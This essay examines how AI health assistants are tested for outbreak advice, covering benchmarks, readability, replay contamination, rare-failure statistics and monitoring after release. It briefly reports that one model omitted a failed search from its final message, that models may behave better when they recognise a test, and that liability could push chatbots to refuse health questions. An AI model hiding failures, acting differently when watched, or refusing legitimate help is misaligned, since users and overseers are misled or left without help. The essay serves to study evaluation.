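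HealthBench Professional still distinguishes between models, partly because OpenAI made it difficult. Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* reports that about a third of the test's conversations come from doctors who were trying to expose weaknesses, and that the hardest conversations appear 3.5 times as often as they normally would. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7, while GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in OpenAI's product for clinicians. OpenAI wrote the test, and its models lead it. GPT-6 Astra also came first among the ten leading models in all six named specialties in *InclusionMed*'s independent run, but that run used OpenAI's criteria and an OpenAI model as the grader.

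Tests of how well an assistant helps clinicians are also a poor substitute for tests of how well it helps the public. *InclusionMed* kept four of 388 candidate benchmarks and added one of its own, but none of the five is mainly about helping patients or the public. It could identify a location for 338 of the 1,034 tasks in those five, and 318 of those 338 were set in the United States. High scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence of how well an assistant would advise a family in Ituri.

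### Official guidance, epidemiology and readability

PubHealthBench is closer to the questions the public asks, since it covers advice on infections, vaccines and travel. GPT-4.5 answered 92.5% of the questions correctly without searching. People without public-health training scored 88% with a search engine and about two minutes per question. When Harris and colleagues removed the answer options, no model scored above 75%. All these models are now old, and *InclusionMed* excluded PubHealthBench because at least three current models scored 85% or more. The test measures whether a model can recall official British advice, but not whether it would detect that the advice had changed.

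*EpiQAL* (Wei, Min and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can reason about how disease spreads through a population. A language model wrote the 1,432 multiple-choice questions about articles from a journal of neglected tropical diseases. Other models checked the questions, and a person reviewed doubtful options. The tested model receives the article with each question, so it does not need to remember the findings.

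| Part | What the model has to do | Questions | Best score (exact matches) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Find a fact stated in the article | 475 | 93.5% |
| B | Combine several findings | 478 | 86.8% |
| C | Choose the conclusion that the evidence supports, without seeing the discussion section | 479 | 81.2% |

One question in part C asks what a study of monkeys shows about a treatment for Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola. The right answer is that it markedly improved survival. One wrong option is that it delayed the disease, a plausible claim that the article doesn't support. When a wrong option was based on speculation or on a study's limitations, the models chose it 21% of the time. An assistant that made the same mistake in an outbreak could report a researcher's guess about airborne spread as a finding.

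The scores probably understate what leading models can do, because the 15 models that Wei and colleagues tested were mostly small or old. The results also don't show that the models understand epidemiology. Two OpenAI models did almost as well on part B without the article, and the researchers acknowledge that good general reading skills might be enough to do well. Every question concerns one finished article, which is a more serious limitation for outbreaks. An assistant following an Ebola outbreak has to compare several unfinished reports from different dates and places, which Wei and colleagues say their test does not cover.

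Even accurate reasoning is of little use if the reader can't follow it. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *REPQA*, a test also known as RephQA, measured this with 533 common health questions from 27 public sources. They tested 25 models and found that most missed the reading level they were asked to write at. One of their measures is the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which estimates the years of American schooling a reader needs:

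grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The advice "Do not touch the sick person. Call the health worker." has ten words, two sentences and 12 syllables, so its Flesch-Kincaid grade is 1.95 + 14.16 − 15.59, or about 0.5. Without the word "not", the advice could kill someone, but its grade would be about 0.6.

Qiu and colleagues therefore also check whether an answer contains the right information by having a second model use it to answer a multiple-choice question. When they trained models to write more simply, readability improved greatly but accuracy often fell because the answers left out too much. The unsafe mpox answer about breastfeeding also left out too much. RephQA mostly covers long-standing health topics such as diabetes, smoking and HIV, so it doesn't show how well a model explains a new disease. The Flesch–Kincaid formula is also meant for English,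 and would be a poor measure of readability in French or Swahili.

### Replaying a past outbreak

In a replay, testers give a model only the information that was available on a given date, collect its answer, then move to the next date. A replay can show whether the model changes its answer when the evidence changes. Nishiura and colleagues did something similar when they tested their correction for fatality ratios on early SARS data.

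Unlike a formula, a language model can recall how SARS ended from its training data. Nearly every current model was trained on years of writing about COVID-19, including the findings that the virus spreads through the air and that hydroxychloroquine failed as a treatment. If a model gives a wise answer to a question dated March 2020, the answer may come from good reasoning or from recall of what happened later. Telling the model to ignore later events does not remove that knowledge.

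Testers can use events from after a model's training cutoff. Wei and colleagues wrote extra questions based on 96 articles published after the release of the models they tested. The models ranked in almost the same order as on the original questions, which suggests that memorised articles had not decided the ranking. An outbreak from 2026 would work the same way for a model trained before May, but not for its successors.

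Search can also expose the assistant to later information during a replay. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka and colleagues, 2025) warns that limiting a search engine to pages from before a certain date does not keep all of it out. Publishers update old pages, and search engines rank results using what people later found important. A fixed collection of saved pages would be safer, but it would not test how the assistant searches the live web.

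### Invented diseases and official exercises

Invented outbreaks are useful for testing because no model could have learned in advance what happens in them. The bixonimania experiment and Mount Sinai's test with made-up medical terms both used invented material to show that chatbots accept fictional conditions. But a model could pass such tests by doubting everything unfamiliar, and then dismiss the first reports of a real outbreak like the one in Mongbwalu.

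Models may also recognise a fictional case as a test and behave better than usual. OpenAI lists this awareness as a limitation of its own alignment tests. Publishing the fictional case online makes it more realistic but can mislead the public, as the fake papers about bixonimania did.

Health agencies rehearse with invented outbreaks too. In April 2025, WHO ran Exercise Polaris, a two-day simulation in which more than 15 countries responded to a fictional virus. In Event 201, held in October 2019, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and its partners used staged news reports to present a fictional coronavirus pandemic to officials and business leaders. The organisers decide what is true and when participants find out, so testers who used such an exercise could judge an assistant's answers against what was knowable at each stage.

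These exercises test how organisations work together, not how a chatbot advises a frightened parent. They also include only the surprises their writers thought of. A model that does well in an exercise has shown that it can handle a realistic sequence of events, but the next outbreak may unfold differently. After COVID-19 appeared, conspiracy theorists cited Event 201 as proof that somebody had planned the pandemic, so organisers have good reason to label all the exercise materials they publish as fictional.

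### Longer conversations and real users

A single-reply test can't show how the assistant uses the user's answer to its question, or whether it gives in when a user insists for the fifth time that ivermectin works. Only 79 of *InclusionMed*'s 388 candidate benchmarks involved several rounds of interaction.

OpenAI tests long conversations about mental health and self-harm with simulated users who respond to what the model says. It checks every reply for policy violations, whereas its standard tests check only the last one. A similar test could simulate someone who worries for several days after contact with an Ebola patient. But simulated people tend to be clearer and more cooperative than real ones, and the simulated patients in Bean and colleagues' study did better than the human participants.

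Another OpenAI test is directly relevant to outbreaks, though it does not concern health. It gives the model a task that would normally require a search, but the search tool is broken. GPT-5.6 Sol was ten times as likely as GPT-6 Astra to leave the failure out of its final message. An assistant that doesn't disclose a failed search could present last month's case count as today's.

Only trials with real users can show whether people make better decisions. Bean and colleagues ran a randomised study with members of the public. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health published a study of 39,849 patient visits to Penda's clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians with an AI tool that checked their decisions made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than clinicians without it. There was no statistically significant difference in how patients said they felt afterwards.

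Such studies take months, and an outbreak can change completely in that time. The clinicians in Nairobi were also treating ordinary illnesses rather than a new disease. A trial during an outbreak would produce better evidence, but researchers could not ethically keep giving one group advice they knew to be dangerous. They would also need to keep updating the assistant, so by the end they might have tested several versions of it.

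### Why averages hide rare failures

A model can rank well overall and still have a serious weakness. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came sixth of 22 models in *InclusionMed*'s overall ranking, but scored only 21.0 on the safety and ethics questions in HealthBench Professional, compared with 62.5 for GPT-6 Astra.

The same model can also answer a question well one time and badly the next. HealthBench measures this by having a model answer each question several times and counting only its worst reply. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, reports that this lowered the scores of 2025 models by about a third.

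Even a fairly reliable model can do badly if it has to be right every time. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering a question correctly on each try, and the tries are independent. The chance that it answers correctly five times in a row is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Testers who asked the question only once would probably miss this inconsistency.

If 1% of an assistant's answers about Ebola are unsafe, people who ask it a million questions will receive 10,000 unsafe answers. Some will ignore the advice or check it with a nurse, but others will act on it.

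A small test could easily miss the problem. If each answer has a 1% chance of being unsafe, the chance that a test with 52 questions, as many as in the mpox study, finds no unsafe answer at all is

0.99⁵² ≈ 0.59

So the assistant would probably get a perfect result. Even if a test of 5,000 questions found no unsafe answers, the true rate could be as high as about 0.06% at the 95% confidence level, or 600 unsafe answers in a million.

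This calculation assumes that failures are random. In an outbreak they would probably cluster, because one outdated page or mistranslated instruction can mislead everybody who asks in the same language or district. The 10,000 unsafe answers might then go mostly to people in the area where the virus is spreading.

### Reporting a test so that others can judge it

The CHART statement (2025), short for Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool, is a checklist for studies of chatbots' health advice. Researchers who follow it report which model and version they tested, when and how they questioned it, and how they judged the answers. The date matters especially in an outbreak, because a reader can't tell whether an answer was wrong without knowing what health authorities had published by that day.

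Good reporting also lets readers discount weak results. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Historical Health Crisis Knowledge in Resource-Limited Settings* (Hasan, 2026) tested four older models on 100 questions about four diseases in Bangladesh. The paper discloses that a data file was missing and that the scores attributed to AI judges were synthetic. Without this disclosure, readers could have taken the combined scores at face value. However, a study that follows a reporting checklist in full can still ask the wrong questions.

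### Monitoring after release

Once an outbreak starts, real conversations are the most informative evidence, and the company can see them while outsiders generally can't. OpenAI runs automated monitors on ChatGPT's health answers. In June 2026 it reported that the share of answers flagged for a possible factual error had fallen by 71% in two months. OpenAI did not give the share itself, so the public can't tell whether it fell from 10% to 3% or from 1% to 0.3%. A monitor with outdated facts would also miss outdated answers, or flag correct ones.

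OpenAI tests new models on conversations in which users have reported a factual error. These conversations make useful tests, but users report only the errors they notice. For example, if an assistant wrongly tells someone that a fever is harmless, that person may never connect the advice with what happened next.

*The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) argues that the invisibility of harmful chatbot advice is itself a major danger. Such advice leaves no record outside the chatbot's company, whereas a doctor's advice is noted in the patient's chart and a harmful drug leads to official reports. The paper describes a 60-year-old man who replaced table salt with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT and was hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors learned about ChatGPT only after days of treatment and could never retrieve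 the conversation.

DeVerna and colleagues want users to have a right to access their own health conversations, so that they can show them to a doctor. They also want a system for reporting, collecting and investigating harmful answers, like the one for drug side effects. Independent researchers would have continuing access in every language the assistant serves, and each company would have to disclose problems it finds itself. DeVerna and colleagues don't think voluntary reports are enough, because a company could decide what counts as harm.

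ChatGPT users can already export their conversations, so the bigger problem is that they have nowhere to send them. A shared reporting system could reveal that people in several countries had received the same wrong advice about Ebola, which no single doctor would notice. It would work less well for the people most at risk, because someone in a village without a clinic is unlikely to file a report, and people who die from following bad advice can't report it. The system could also be too slow, since reports about drugs can take months to show a pattern and the whole hantavirus outbreak lasted two months.

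DeVerna and colleagues recommend that companies have their chatbots answer health questions only from sources that professional medical societies have vetted. This would keep out false cures, but also the first reports of a new disease, which no society would have had time to vet. DeVerna and colleagues would also extend doctors' malpractice liability to chatbots that give medical guidance. This would give companies a strong reason to prevent harm, but they might respond by having their chatbots refuse health questions, including from people with no doctor to ask.

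The most serious objection to outside monitoring is privacy. A conversation about Ebola may reveal where someone has travelled, whom they touched and whether they broke quarantine. A government that punishes "rumours" could use the same records to find people who asked about unreported cases. Removing names may not conceal a person's identity in a small town with one known patient. DeVerna and colleagues accept that any monitoring scheme must specify who can see what data and how it is protected. They also point out that the European Union already requires very large online platforms to give researchers access to data, but the platforms have fallen well short of complying.

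Careful review is also expensive. ChatGPT handles billions of health messages a week, according to OpenAI, and doctors had reviewed about 700,000 example answers in total by June 2026. Even if all of those answers had come from a single week, they would be less than 0.1% of that week's messages. Reviewing a random sample costs much less, and a few thousand answers are enough to estimate a 1% failure rate. But a company would need to review about 300,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing even one example of a failure that happens once in 100,000. During an outbreak, reviewers would also need to know what the health authorities had said on the day of each answer, and the doctors who know this best are busy treating patients.
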